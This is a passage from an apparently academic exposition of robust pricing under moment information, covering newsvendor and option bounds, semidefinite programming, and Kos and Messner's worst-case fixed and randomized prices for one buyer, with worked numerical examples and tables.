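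The same mathematics came up independently in finance. A call option is the right to buy a share on a given date at a fixed price $K$, called the strike. If the share is then worth $S$, the option pays $(S-K)^+$, which is the newsvendor's shortage with the share price in place of demand and the strike in place of the order. If no one can make a riskless profit, there is a distribution of the future share price under which every asset costs its average payoff, apart from interest. In 1987 Andrew Lo used this to bound the price of an option using only the mean and variance of that distribution. His upper bound is the same as Scarf's bound on the shortage, including the case for small $K$.

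Suppose the share costs 100, interest is zero, the standard deviation of the share price at expiry is 30, and the strike is 110. The option can't be worth more than $\frac12(\sqrt{900+100}-10)$, or about 10.8. The Black–Scholes formula, which assumes a lognormal share price, gives about 7.9 with the same mean and standard deviation. If the option trades at 12, then either the true standard deviation is above 30 or someone can make a riskless profit. Today's share price gives the mean but not the variance, so the bound is only as accurate as the variance estimate. Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *On the Relation Between Option and Stock Prices*, studied how the two prices are related assuming only that there is no arbitrage.

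### More moments

With three or more moments it is harder to find the best polynomial by drawing one. The requirement that $q$ stay below $r$ is really infinitely many requirements, one for each value. Bertsimas and Popescu replace them with a single one. A polynomial $g$ of degree $2k$ in one variable is non-negative everywhere exactly when it is a sum of squares, and this is the same as being able to write

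$$g(v)=e^{\top}Xe,\qquad e=(1,v,v^2,\dots,v^k),$$

for some symmetric matrix $X$ with no negative eigenvalues. If values are confined to a range from 0 to $a$, the substitution $v=at^2/(1+t^2)$ turns the problem into one where $t$ can be any number. A problem with linear constraints and a matrix condition of this sort is a semidefinite program, and computers solve such programs efficiently.

The best bound can be harder to compute when there are several random quantities. Bertsimas and Popescu show that it can still be computed efficiently from known means and covariances if the quantities can take any value, including negative ones. If they can't be negative, or if third moments are also known, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm has a running time that stays manageable as the number of quantities grows. Demands and buyers' values can't be negative, so the hard case is the relevant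 one. Guo and colleagues solve it for the total of two demands, and even that formula has six cases.

The table shows how the guaranteed probability of selling to a single buyer at a price of 1/4 changes with each extra moment the seller knows. The moments are those of the uniform distribution on [0, 1], under which the true probability of a sale is 0.75. Probability mass listed at 1/4 lies just below 1/4, so the buyer does not buy.

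| What the seller knows | Guaranteed chance of a sale | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Range and mean | 0.333 | 2/3 at 1/4, 1/3 at 1 |
| Range, mean and variance | 0.429 | 4/7 at 1/4, 3/7 at 5/6 |
| Range and first three moments | 0.473 | 0.042 at 0, 0.485 at 1/4, 0.473 at 0.8 |

The certificate in the first row is the straight line $(v-\frac14)/\frac34$, and in the third row it is a cubic. The gains are shrinking, and the guarantee is still far below 0.75. The worst-case distribution still puts a large group of buyers just under the price with nobody near them, and knowing a few more moments can't rule that out.

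### Restricting the shape

If the seller believes that values have a single-peaked (unimodal) distribution, she can rule out that worst case more directly. By a theorem of Khinchin, drawing a value from a single-peaked distribution is equivalent to drawing an endpoint $Y$ from some other distribution and then picking a point uniformly at random between the peak and $Y$. Nature's problem is then an ordinary moment problem again, with the distribution of $Y$ as the unknown.

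In the example the effect is drastic. Let the peak be at $m$. For the values to have mean 1/2, the endpoints must have mean $1-m$, and the variance of the values is

$$\tfrac13E[(Y-m)^2]-\big(\tfrac12-m\big)^2 .$$

The variance is largest when $Y$ is always 0 or 1. It then equals 1/12 wherever the peak is, and the values are spread evenly over the whole range. The uniform distribution is therefore the only single-peaked distribution between 0 and 1 with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, so the guarantee rises from 0.429 to 0.75.

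That is a coincidence of these figures, which again put the moments on the boundary. For a more typical result, suppose the seller doesn't know the upper limit of 1. The worst place for the peak is then at the price itself, 1/4, so the average of $Y-\frac14$ is 1/2 and the average of its square is 7/16. A sale occurs exactly when $Y$ exceeds 1/4, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this has probability at least $\frac14\div\frac7{16}=\frac47$. The bound is attained when 3/7 of the buyers have values equal to the price and the rest are spread evenly from 1/4 to 9/8. The seller gains 14 percentage points from knowing that there is one peak, more than she gained from the variance or the third moment.

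Chen, He and colleagues (2017), in *The discrete moment problem with nonconvex shape constraints*, credit Popescu with a general method that uses semidefinite programs to handle symmetric and single-peaked distributions. Perakis and Roels used it to find newsvendor orders less cautious than Scarf's. Chen and colleagues study two other restrictions, for distributions on a finite list of values. In a log-concave distribution, the square of each probability is at least the product of its two neighbours. In a distribution with an increasing failure rate, the share of buyers with value exactly $v$, among those with value $v$ or above, never falls as $v$ rises. Economists often assume one or the other, partly because an increasing failure rate keeps Myerson's virtual value increasing.

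Neither restriction gives a convex set, since a mixture of two log-concave distributions can have two peaks. Linear and semidefinite programs therefore no longer apply, but the worst cases still have a simple structure. With $m$ known moments and log-concavity, some worst distribution consists of at most $m$ pieces, and within each piece the probability changes by a constant factor from one value to the next. Such a distribution looks far more like a real market than two isolated groups do.

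### Proving a mechanism optimal

Everything so far concerns nature's reply to a given price or order. To show that a mechanism $M^*$ has the highest guarantee of all, one looks for a distribution $F^*$ in the ambiguity set such that

$$R(M,F^*)\ \le\ R(M^*,F^*)\ \le\ R(M^*,F)$$

for every mechanism $M$ and every distribution $F$ in the set. These are the two saddle-point inequalities as Che uses them. Together they settle the matter quickly. The guarantee of any $M$ is at most its revenue against $F^*$. By the left inequality this is at most $R(M^*,F^*)$, and by the right inequality $R(M^*,F^*)$ is the guarantee of $M^*$.

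The two halves can be checked separately. In the left half the distribution is known, so Myerson's theory applies. The right half is a moment problem, and a dual certificate proves that this half holds.

There is a method for finding the pair, though it takes some guesswork. It is easiest to follow with one buyer and a seller who may draw her price at random.

The first step is to guess the support of the worst-case distribution, for example the interval from some lowest value $\alpha$ to the top of the range.

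The second is to make the seller indifferent. She will only mix between prices if they earn the same, so every price $v$ in the range must earn the same amount. That amount is $\alpha$, since everyone buys at the lowest price, and therefore

$$P(V\ge v)=\frac{\alpha}{v}.$$

This is the equal-revenue distribution, with the remaining probability placed at the top value. The known moments determine $\alpha$. Below the top, the density is $\alpha/v^2$, so the virtual value is $v-v=0$. No mechanism earns the seller more than $\alpha$. Ryan and Ghate explain this through extreme points. Revenue is linear in the rule that gives each buyer's chance of getting the good, so an extreme rule maximizes it. Because that chance can't fall as the value rises, each extreme rule jumps from 0 to 1 at a single value, which makes it a posted price. This proves the left inequality.

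In the third step, the seller's revenue has to match a polynomial on nature's support. If she draws her price from a density $g$, a buyer with value $v$ pays on average

$$t(v)=\int_0^v x\,g(x)\,dx .$$

By complementary slackness, $t$ equals the certificate $q$ on the interval where nature puts probability. Differentiating both sides gives $v\,g(v)=q'(v)$, so $g(v)=q'(v)/v$. If the seller knows only the mean, $q$ is a straight line and the density of her price is proportional to $1/v$. The slope follows from the requirement that total probability equal 1.

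The last step is to check that $q$ also lies below $t$ outside the support. With a known mean, $q$ is a line that crosses zero at $\alpha$. Below $\alpha$ the line is negative and the seller earns nothing, so the inequality holds.

Carrasco, Farinha Luz and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal selling mechanisms under moment conditions*, solved the one-buyer problem for any number of known moments. With $N$ known moments, the buyer's payment is a polynomial of degree $N$ in her value, except where that polynomial is negative or falling. There they replace it with the lowest non-negative, non-decreasing function above it, because the buyer will report her value honestly only if the payment never falls as her value rises.

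Nature's distribution in this solution covers a whole interval, even though two or three values would have been enough. Since $t$ and $q$ agree on the interval, every distribution on it with the right moments is equally bad for the seller, but only the equal-revenue distribution also leaves her without a better price.

If extra information shrinks the ambiguity set but the set still contains $F^*$, both inequalities still hold, so the problem doesn't need to be solved again. *Robustly Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (2021) uses this to handle several limits on the spread of values at once. It solves the problem with only the tightest limit, then shows that the resulting worst-case distribution satisfies the others.

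### Where the method fails

The recipe relies on a convex ambiguity set, and requiring independent values makes the set nonconvex. Suppose two buyers have values between 0 and 1, each with mean 1/2, and the seller runs a second-price auction without a reserve, so she earns the lower value. The polynomial $v_1+v_2-1$ never exceeds the lower value and has mean zero, so it certifies that expected revenue is at least zero. If the values may be correlated, this bound is exact, because Nature can always give one buyer a value of 1 and the other a value of 0. If the values are independent draws from one distribution, that choice is not allowed and the auction earns at least 1/4, so the bound is still valid but much too low. Adding more moments of the same kind doesn't fix this. Articles on independent values therefore use other techniques, such as minimising revenue point by point.

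It can also be unclear whether a saddle point exists. *Robust Optimality of Bundling Goods Beyond Finite Variance* (2025) reports a 2024 proof by Chen and colleagues that, for one good, the order of moves makes no difference if the seller may randomise. According to the same article, no such result appears to be known for several goods with independent values.

If the seller may not randomise, a saddle point generally doesn't exist, even with one good and one buyer. Against a fixed price below the mean, nature puts some probability on values just under that price. The seller would then want to lower her price slightly to capture those sales, and nature would move the probability down again. A seller who commits to a fixed price therefore earns less than the amount nature could hold her to by choosing the distribution first. She would gain the difference by randomising, since a seller who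 already knows the distribution needs only one price. Suzdaltsev accepts this loss, arguing that a seller may find it hard to convince buyers that she will really draw her price at random.

The duality half of the method still works, because nature's problem for a given mechanism is still a linear program. One can find the certificate for every mechanism in the class and compare the guarantees. This takes a long argument for auctions, but with a fixed price and one buyer, the seller only has to choose the price that maximises the price times the guaranteed chance of a sale.

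## One fixed price for one buyer

A seller who posts a price $p$ collects $p$ if the buyer's value $V$ is at least $p$, and nothing otherwise. She faces the same kind of moment problem as Scarf's shop, with a different payoff. The shop's average sales are

$$E[\min(Q,D)]=\int_0^Q P(D>t)\,dt,$$

the area under the demand curve up to $Q$. The seller's expected revenue is $p\,P(V\ge p)$, which is a single rectangle under the same kind of curve. To shrink the area, nature has to lower the curve over a whole stretch. To shrink the rectangle, it only has to move some buyers to just below one price.

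Suppose demand for newspapers and a buyer's value for an item both have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50. A shop that stocks 50 papers still sells 40 on average in the worst case. A seller who charges the buyer 50 has an expected revenue of only 25 in the worst case.

### Only the mean

Suppose first that the seller knows the mean $\mu$ and that values are not negative, but knows no upper bound on them. Kos and Messner (2015) proved in *Selling to the mean* that she cannot guarantee any positive expected revenue. Suppose the buyer's value is $h$ with probability $\mu/h$ and zero otherwise. The mean is $\mu$ whatever $h$ is, and a price of $p$ earns $p\mu/h$ on average, which tends to zero as $h$ grows. For example, if the mean is 0.5 and the price is 0.3, the buyer may value the object at 500 with probability 0.001 and at zero otherwise. The seller then earns 0.0003 on average.

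Drawing the price at random does not help. The seller still makes a sale only when the value is $h$, so her expected revenue is at most $\mu/h$ times her average price, and this bound tends to zero as $h$ grows. The proof assumes that the average price is finite, but the result holds without this assumption because $\frac1h\int_0^h t\,dH(t)$ tends to zero for any price distribution $H$. With one buyer, every incentive-compatible mechanism is equivalent to a random price, so no mechanism does better. Knowing the mean to ten decimal places, rather than only that it lies between 1 and 2, does not help either.

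### The mean and the highest possible value

Now let the seller also know that no value exceeds $\bar\theta$. The straight-line certificate from the last section shows that the chance of a sale at a price below the mean is at least $(\mu-p)/(\bar\theta-p)$. Write $s$ for $\bar\theta-p$. The guarantee is then

$$p\,\frac{\mu-p}{\bar\theta-p}=\bar\theta+(\bar\theta-\mu)-s-\frac{\bar\theta(\bar\theta-\mu)}{s}.$$

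The last two terms have a fixed product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $s=\sqrt{\bar\theta(\bar\theta-\mu)}$. This gives Kos and Messner's price and guarantee:

$$p^*=\bar\theta-\sqrt{\bar\theta(\bar\theta-\mu)},\qquad \left(\sqrt{\bar\theta}-\sqrt{\bar\theta-\mu}\right)^2 .$$

In the running example, the price is $1-\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.293, and the guaranteed expected revenue is about 0.086. Under the worst distribution, the buyer's value is just under 0.293 with probability 71% and equal to 1 with probability 29%.

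If the highest possible value rises from 1 to 2 and the mean stays at 0.5, the guarantee falls from 0.086 to 0.036. If it rises to 10, the guarantee is 0.006. The guarantee falls even though the buyer may value the good more, because a higher maximum allows a distribution with the same mean to have more low values and fewer high ones. The price hardly changes. It is 0.268 when the maximum is 2 and 0.253 when the maximum is 10, and it never falls below half the mean.

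### The mean and a measure of spread

If the seller has no ceiling but knows the variance, she can use the bound on the chance of a sale from the last section. Let $x=\mu-p$ be the distance of her price below the mean. Her guarantee is

$$(\mu-x)\,\frac{x^2}{x^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives

$$-\frac{1}{\mu-x}+\frac2x-\frac{2x}{x^2+\sigma^2}=0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x^3+3\sigma^2x-2\sigma^2\mu=0 .$$

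The left-hand side of the cubic rises with $x$, so there is exactly one positive solution. Substituting it into the guarantee gives $x^3/(2\sigma^2)=\mu-\frac32x$. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of ½, the cubic is $x^3+\frac34x-\frac12=0$ and its solution is $x=\frac12$. The price is $\mu-x=\frac12$ and the guarantee is ¼. In the worst case, the buyer's value is equally likely to be just under ½ or about 1.5.

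Azar and Micali (2012), in *Parametric Digital Auctions*, derived this price for goods that a seller can copy without limit, such as music or software. One sale never prevents another, so she can set each buyer's price separately, and the guarantees add up however the buyers' values are related. If the standard deviation is no larger than the mean, as with every distribution that has an increasing failure rate, her expected revenue from each buyer is at least 10.5% of the mean.

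The variance can be a poor guide when a few values are very high, because it squares their distance from the mean. Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making*, use the mean absolute deviation (MAD) instead, which they write as $d$. Without a ceiling on values, their bound takes only a few steps. Deviations above and below the mean cancel, so the average shortfall below the mean is $d/2$. Every buyer whose value is at most $p$ falls short by at least $x$. The share of such buyers is therefore at most $d/2x$, and the guarantee is

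$$(\mu-x)\left(1-\frac{d}{2x}\right)=\mu+\frac d2-x-\frac{\mu d}{2x}.$$

The same step as before gives $x=\sqrt{\mu d/2}$. The price is $\mu-\sqrt{\mu d/2}$, and the guarantee is $\big(\sqrt\mu-\sqrt{d/2}\big)^2$.

The table applies these formulas to the running example. The variance (1/12) and MAD (1/4) are those of the uniform distribution, and the last column shows the revenue from each price if values are actually uniform.

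| What the seller knows | Price | Guarantee | Revenue if values are uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | any | 0 | depends on the price |
| Mean and highest value | 0.293 | 0.086 | 0.207 |
| Mean and variance | 0.238 | 0.107 | 0.182 |
| Mean and MAD | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| The whole distribution | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A higher guarantee does not always mean higher revenue. The seller who knows the mean and the highest value has the lowest positive guarantee, but she earns more in the uniform market than the sellers who know the variance or the MAD, because her price happens to be closer to 0.5. Knowing the MAD gives a better guarantee than knowing the variance in the uniform market, but not in every market. If half the buyers value the object at 0.8 and half at 1.2, knowing the variance guarantees 0.490 and knowing the MAD guarantees 0.468.

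### When a wider spread raises the price

In both formulas a wider spread means a lower price. For the variance, dividing the cubic by $\sigma^2$ gives $x^3/\sigma^2+3x=2\mu$, so if $\sigma$ rises, $x$ must rise too, and the price moves further below the mean. The price falls because a wider spread reduces the guaranteed chance of a sale proportionally more at prices close to the mean. With a mean of 1, doubling the standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts that chance from 14% to 4% at a price of 0.9, but only from 80% to 50% at a price of 0.5. However wide the spread, the price stays above a third of the mean.

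A seller who knows the distribution often prices differently. *Mean-Variance Finite-Menu Pricing* (van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden, 2026) plots her best price for lognormal and gamma distributions with a mean of 1. As the standard deviation grows, the price first falls and then climbs above the mean, at which point she is selling only to the few buyers who will pay a lot. A seller who knows only the mean and variance never makes this switch with a fixed price, because there may be too few such buyers to be worth pursuing.

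The seller does switch if she also knows the highest possible value, as van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden (2024) showed in *Distributionally robust monopoly pricing*. Suzdaltsev had stated the result without proof in an early draft of his work on auctions. Without a ceiling on values, a tiny group of very high values can produce a large variance. A ceiling rules this out, so a large variance requires a sizeable group near the top, which the seller can target.

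The certificate for a high price is the parabola

$$q(v)=\frac{v(v-p)}{\bar\theta(\bar\theta-p)} .$$

It is zero at 0 and at $p$, negative in between, and rises to 1 at $\bar\theta$, so it never exceeds the payoff from a sale. Its average is $(\mu^2+\sigma^2-p\mu)/\bar\theta(\bar\theta-p)$, which goes up with the variance. Nature's reply puts buyers at 0, just under $p$ and at $\bar\theta$. Multiplying the average by $p$ and maximising gives the price

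$$p_h=\bar\theta-\sqrt{\bar\theta\left(\bar\theta-\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)} .$$

The seller compares the guarantee of this price with that of the low price from the cubic and takes the better one. For a mean of 0.5:

| Standard deviation | Price, no ceiling | Guarantee | Price, values at most 1 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.330 | 0.245 | 0.330 | 0.245 |
| 0.2 | 0.269 | 0.154 | 0.269 | 0.154 |
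| 0.3 | 0.235 | 0.103 | 0.235 | 0.103 |
| 0.4 | 0.215 | 0.072 | 0.576 | 0.166 |
| 0.5 | 0.202 | 0.053 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The switch comes at a standard deviation of about 0.31, where the best price jumps from 0.23 to 0.45. The standard deviation in the last row is the largest possible, so the seller knows she is in the second market of the opening table.

Roos and colleagues found a similar pattern for the MAD, with an additional middle stage. When values lie between 0 and 1 with mean 0.5, the best price falls until the MAD reaches 1/4, equals the mean until the MAD reaches 1/3, and then rises towards 1. The uniform distribution has a MAD of exactly 1/4, so a seller who knows the range, mean and MAD can charge either 0.25 or 0.5, and each price guarantees an expected revenue of 0.125. If she knew only the mean and the range, a price of 0.5 would guarantee nothing. A MAD of 1/4 provides the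 guarantee because it means the buyer's value is above 0.5 with probability at least 1/4.

### Why a seller might know only the mean

It is a little strange to know only the mean and range of a distribution. In *Robust Selling Mechanisms*, Carrasco, Farinha Luz and colleagues (2015) argue that a seller may have enough data to estimate the mean, for instance by relating the prices of similar goods to their features, but too little to estimate the whole distribution. This is plausible, but a seller with that much data could usually say something about the spread too.

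Wolitzky and Carroll give a better explanation of why someone might know only the mean. In *Mechanism design with maxmin agents*, Wolitzky (2016) studied trade between a buyer and a seller who each know only the other's expected value. He argued that people are in this position when they are unsure how much the other side can find out. Carrasco and colleagues credit Carroll with applying the same idea to a seller who sets the terms.

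Suppose the buyer and the seller agree that the good is worth 0.5 to the buyer on average. The seller sets the terms, and the buyer may then read reviews, try a sample or ask a friend before deciding. The most she will pay is her revised estimate of the good's value. Her possible revised estimates must average 0.5, because if she expected to revise upwards on average, her first estimate should already have been higher. The seller therefore knows the mean and range of what the buyer will be willing to pay, but nothing else about the distribution, because the seller doesn't know what the buyer can find out.

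The ambiguity set can then contain every distribution on the range with the right mean. For example, if the good will turn out to be worth either 0 or 1 to the buyer, her estimate is the probability that it is worth 1, and a suitable test can produce any distribution of that probability with mean 0.5. The four markets in the opening table correspond to four kinds of test. The buyer learns nothing in the first market and learns exactly what the good is worth in the second. In the third, her estimate may end up anywhere in the range. In the fourth, the test nearly always lowers her estimate slightly and very occasionally shows that the good is worth the maximum.

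The argument assumes that the seller knows the buyer's first estimate, although buyers presumably start with different ones. In Carroll's more general model, as Carrasco and colleagues describe it, the seller knows the distribution of first estimates and guards against what buyers may learn afterwards. The ambiguity set is also smaller if the seller knows more about what the good may be worth. For example, if its true worth to the buyer is uniform between 0 and 1, no test can leave half the buyers sure that it is worthless and half sure that it is worth 1.

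When a buyer is still learning what a good is worth, his estimates can't vary more than its true worth does. A seller who knows the variance of the true worth therefore has an upper limit on the variance of the estimates, but no lower limit above zero, because the buyer may learn nothing.

### Moments known with error

Sellers estimate the moments and may know only an interval for each. If values have no upper limit, the seller needs only the lowest mean and the highest variance. For a fixed price, this follows because the bound on the chance of a sale rises with the mean and falls with the variance. Kos and Messner proved the same for random prices. They take any distribution with a higher mean and shift it down, setting any negative values to zero, which can't raise the variance or the seller's revenue. The bound for the MAD works the same way, so a seller who uses the MAD instead of the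 variance needs only the lowest mean and the highest MAD.

Suppose a seller has estimated a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and trusts each figure to within 0.1. She should calculate with 0.9 and 0.6, which gives a price of 0.41 and a guarantee of 0.164. If the estimates were exact, she could charge 0.5 and guarantee 0.25. Charging 0.5 despite the uncertainty still guarantees 0.154, so adjusting the price recovers only 0.01 of the loss.

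With a known ceiling, a lower limit on the variance can matter too. The high price $p_h$ is profitable only if there are enough buyers near the top, and a small variance is possible without them. A seller who knows only an upper limit on the variance therefore can't use $p_h$. In the running example, she uses the cubic if the limit on the standard deviation is below 0.35. Above that, she charges 0.293, as if she knew only the mean and the range.

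Van Eck and colleagues (2024) solve the general case, in which the standard deviation lies between two known limits. The best price is always one of three: the low price calculated from the upper limit, the high price calculated from the lower limit, or the price based on the mean and the range alone. If the standard deviation is between 0.3 and 0.4, the seller should charge 0.434, which guarantees her 0.094. If it is between 0.2 and 0.4, she should charge 0.293, which guarantees her 0.086. Knowing these wider limits does not raise her guarantee, because the worst distribution for that price has a standard deviation of 0.32, which is within them.

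## Random prices for one buyer

The best fixed price in the running example is 0.293, and it guarantees revenue of only 0.086 because nature can put 71% of the buyers just below it. Nature can do that only because it knows the price. Suppose instead that the seller announces the probability of each price, nature then picks the distribution of values, and the seller draws the price last. Putting many buyers just below 0.293 now reduces revenue much less, because the seller will probably charge a different price.

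A seller who knows the distribution gains nothing from this. Her expected revenue from a random price is an average of what the individual prices would earn, so at least one of them earns that much by itself. A seller who does not know the distribution can gain, because each price has its own worst distribution and nature has to pick one distribution to use against all of them. If $R(p,F)$ is the revenue from price $p$ under distribution $F$, then

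$$\min_F\ E_p[R(p,F)]\ \ge\ E_p\big[\min_F R(p,F)\big].$$

Kos and Messner give an example in which the buyer's value lies between 0 and 1 and has mean 3/4. The best fixed price is 1/2, which guarantees the seller 0.25, while a price of 1/3 guarantees about 0.208. Suppose the seller instead tosses a fair coin to choose between these two prices. If the value is equally likely to be just under 1/2 or exactly 1, the buyer always buys at 1/3, and the seller earns 0.292 on average. The worst distribution for the coin toss puts the value just under 1/3 with probability 3/8 and at 1 otherwise. The seller then earns 0.260 on average, which is still more than either price guarantees alone.

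### The best random price for a known mean and highest value

To find the best distribution of prices, Kos and Messner look for a saddle point, using the earlier method for worst-case distributions. Let $\bar\theta$ be the highest possible value, $\mu$ the mean, and $\tau$ the lowest price the seller ever charges.

On nature's side, the recipe gives the equal-revenue distribution, under which every price from $\tau$ to $\bar\theta$ earns $\tau$:

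$$F(v)=1-\frac{\tau}{v}\quad\text{for }\tau\le v<\bar\theta,$$

with the remaining probability, $\tau/\bar\theta$, on the highest value. The mean then determines $\tau$. The mean of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve $P(V\ge v)$, which here equals 1 up to $\tau$ and $\tau/v$ after that, so

$$\tau+\int_\tau^{\bar\theta}\frac{\tau}{v}\,dv=\tau\Big(1+\ln\frac{\bar\theta}{\tau}\Big)=\mu .$$

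The middle expression rises with $\tau$ from zero to $\bar\theta$, so there is exactly one solution, which is $\tau\approx0.187$ in the running example. Nature gives 18.7% of the buyers a value of 1 and spreads the others between 0.187 and 1, with more of them near 0.187.

*Screening with Limited Information* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2021) uses a picture to explain why nature can't push an informed seller's revenue below $\tau$. In the picture, the area under the curve is a fixed amount of dirt, and nature runs a roller over it to press it as flat as possible. If no price earns more than $\pi$, the curve can't rise above $\pi/v$ or above 1, so the area under it is at most $\pi(1+\ln(\bar\theta/\pi))$. Since the area has to be $\mu$, $\pi$ can't be smaller than $\tau$. If $\pi$ equals $\tau$, the dirt has to fill all the space under these limits, so the equal-revenue distribution is the only worst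 one.

On the seller's side, the recipe used a dual certificate to show that the average payment rises in a straight line, and comparing two-point distributions leads to the same result. Let $t(v)$ be what a buyer with value $v$ pays on average, given the seller's distribution of prices. Suppose a distribution puts some buyers at a value $v$ below the mean and the rest at $\bar\theta$, in proportions that make the mean $\mu$. Its revenue is the height, at $\mu$, of the line from $(v,t(v))$ to $(\bar\theta,t(\bar\theta))$. Kos and Messner show that this height has to be the same for every $v$. If some pair earned the seller less than the equal-revenue distribution does, nature would switch to that pair. If some pair earned her more, nature could lower her revenue by giving that pair slightly less weight in its mixture. The same argument applies to pairs made of $\tau$ and a value above the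 mean. The heights are all equal only if the points $(v,t(v))$ lie on one straight line.

So the average payment rises in a straight line from zero at $\tau$, with some slope $a$. As the recipe showed, the price then has a density proportional to $1/v$:

$$h(v)=\frac{a}{v},\qquad a=\frac{1}{\ln(\bar\theta/\tau)} .$$

In the running example $a$ is about 0.596. The seller never charges less than 0.187, she charges less than 0.432 half the time, and her average price is 0.485. Kos and Messner prove that this is the only optimal distribution of prices.

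### Why only the mean matters

Against any distribution of values, the seller's expected revenue is

$$a\,E[(V-\tau)^+].$$

The kinked function $(V-\tau)^+$ is the newsvendor's shortage, with the lowest price $\tau$ in place of the order. In Scarf's problem the worst distribution makes the average shortage as large as possible, whereas here it makes the average of $(V-\tau)^+$ as small as possible. Since $(V-\tau)^+$ is at least $V-\tau$, its average is at least $\mu-\tau$, with equality when $V$ is never below $\tau$. The guarantee is therefore $a(\mu-\tau)$, which equals $\tau$ because $\tau$ solves $\ln(\bar\theta/\tau)=(\mu-\tau)/\tau$.

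If every buyer's value is at least $\tau$, the seller earns the same under any distribution with the known mean. Kos and Messner describe this as insurance against what she doesn't know. If some buyers have values below $\tau$, she earns more, because the others must have higher values to keep the mean the same.

The table compares this random price with the best fixed price. The first four markets are those in the opening table, divided by 100.

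| How buyers value the object | Revenue at a fixed price of 0.293 | Revenue with the random price |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.187 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.146 | 0.242 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.207 | 0.197 |
| 50 in 51 at 0.49, 1 in 51 at 1 | 0.293 | 0.187 |
| 71% just under 0.293, 29% at 1 | 0.086 | 0.187 |
| Equal-revenue distribution | 0.187 | 0.187 |

The fixed price earns more in three of the six markets, including the uniform one, where the difference is small. The random price earns more when many buyers value the good at zero or just under 0.293. A seller who finds the fifth market absurd may well prefer the fixed price, but then her ambiguity set omits something she knows.

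The best fixed price does worst relative to the random price when the mean is low compared with the highest value. With values up to 1, the fixed price guarantees 13% of what the random price does if the mean is 0.1, 46% if it is 0.5 and 80% if it is 0.9. Kos and Messner prove that this share falls to zero as the mean does. The share also falls if the mean stays at 0.5 and the highest value rises. At a highest value of 10, the random price guarantees 0.087 and the fixed price only 0.006.

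Carrasco and colleagues derived the same payments with Lagrange multipliers and pointed out that they have the shape of a call option's payoff. This shape suits a setting where the buyer is still learning what the good is worth. Anything she learns spreads out her estimate, and this never lowers the expected payment $a(V-\tau)^+$, for the same reason that a volatile share price doesn't hurt the owner of an option.

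### Knowing the variance

Now let the seller know the mean and the standard deviation $\sigma$, but no highest value. Nature again uses an equal-revenue distribution, from some lowest value $\pi$ to a highest value $k$, which is now nature's own choice. Two equations determine them. The mean gives $\pi(1+\ln(k/\pi))=\mu$, and the average of $V^2$ gives $\pi(2k-\pi)=\mu^2+\sigma^2$. Solving the first equation for $k$ and putting the result into the second gives

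$$\mu^2+\sigma^2=\pi^2\left(2e^{\mu/\pi-1}-1\right),$$

and the guarantee is $\pi$. For a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of ½, $\pi$ is about 0.41 and $k$ about 1.73. The best fixed price for the same two moments is ½, with a guarantee of 0.25.

With two known moments the average payment is a parabola instead of a line. Kos and Messner find that the price has density

$$h(v)=a\Big(\frac1v-\frac1k\Big)\quad\text{for }\pi\le v\le k,$$

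so high prices are rarer than they were with a known highest value, and the density shrinks to zero at $k$. There is a reason it has to. Beyond $k$ the payment stays flat, since no price is that high. The parabola is the seller's dual certificate and has to stay below the payment, so it must reach its peak at $k$. If the density were still positive there, the parabola would go on rising and nature could gain by moving a few buyers to very high values.

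In the running example, knowing the variance of the uniform distribution instead of the highest value raises the guarantee from 0.187 to 0.190. The highest price is then 0.973, so also knowing that no value exceeds 1 changes nothing. With a fixed price, the same switch raises the guarantee more, from 0.086 to 0.107. The gain is smaller with a random price because randomizing already makes most of the spread irrelevant.

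Kos and Messner note that, to a seller who knows the mean, knowing the highest value and knowing the standard deviation can be worth exactly the same. The worst distribution for a mean of 0.5 and a highest value of 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.298. A seller who knows the mean and that standard deviation, but no highest value, also gets 0.187 and draws her price from the same range, but she draws lower prices more often. In principle, one could therefore tell from a seller's prices which of the two she knows.

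Chen and colleagues study a seller who knows both the highest possible value and the exact variance. For a mean of 0.5 and values up to 1, the guarantees are as follows.

| Standard deviation | Best fixed price | Best random price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| 0.2 | 0.154 | 0.229 |
| 0.3 | 0.103 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 | 0.166 | 0.252 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Both columns fall and then rise. Up to a standard deviation of 0.298, nature narrows the range of its equal-revenue distribution to keep the variance down. Beyond that, it adds variance by giving some buyers a value of zero. The seller's price distribution also changes form at this point. At a standard deviation of 0.4, the lowest price is 0.374 and the density is proportional to $2-0.374/v$, which rises with the price, so she charges high prices more often than low ones. The fixed price rises for the same reason, but in a single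 jump at a standard deviation of about 0.31.

### Any number of moments

Carrasco and colleagues proved in 2018 that the pattern continues. With $N$ known moments, as mentioned earlier, the buyer's payment follows a polynomial $q$ of degree $N$ except where $q$ is negative or falling. They call this payment the non-negative monotonic hull of $q$:

$$T(v)=\max\Big\{0,\ \max_{u\le v}q(u)\Big\}.$$

"Non-negative" means that $T$ is never below zero, because the seller has no reason to pay buyers for turning up. "Monotonic" means that $T$ never falls as the value rises. If it did, buyers with the lower value would report the higher one and pay less for at least as good a chance of getting the good. "Hull" means that $T$ is the lowest function that meets both conditions and is never below $q$. Where $q$ dips, $T$ stays flat until $q$ is back at its earlier height, and the seller never sets a price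 in that stretch. With one or two moments $q$ has no such dip, but with three it is a cubic and can have one.

To see why the payment takes this form, begin with any mechanism and the polynomial that certifies its guarantee. The mechanism's payments are non-negative, they never fall, and they are never below the polynomial, so they are at least as high as the hull. Now replace them with the hull. The polynomial still certifies the same guarantee. The replacement also leaves the seller with probability to spare, because every rise in payments uses some up. To collect 0.01 more from everyone with a value of 0.5 or above, she has to put an extra 0.02 of probability on a price of 0.5. In general, the payments $T$ need a total probability of

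$$\int\frac{dT(v)}{v},$$

which can't exceed 1. Carrasco and colleagues call this a resource constraint.

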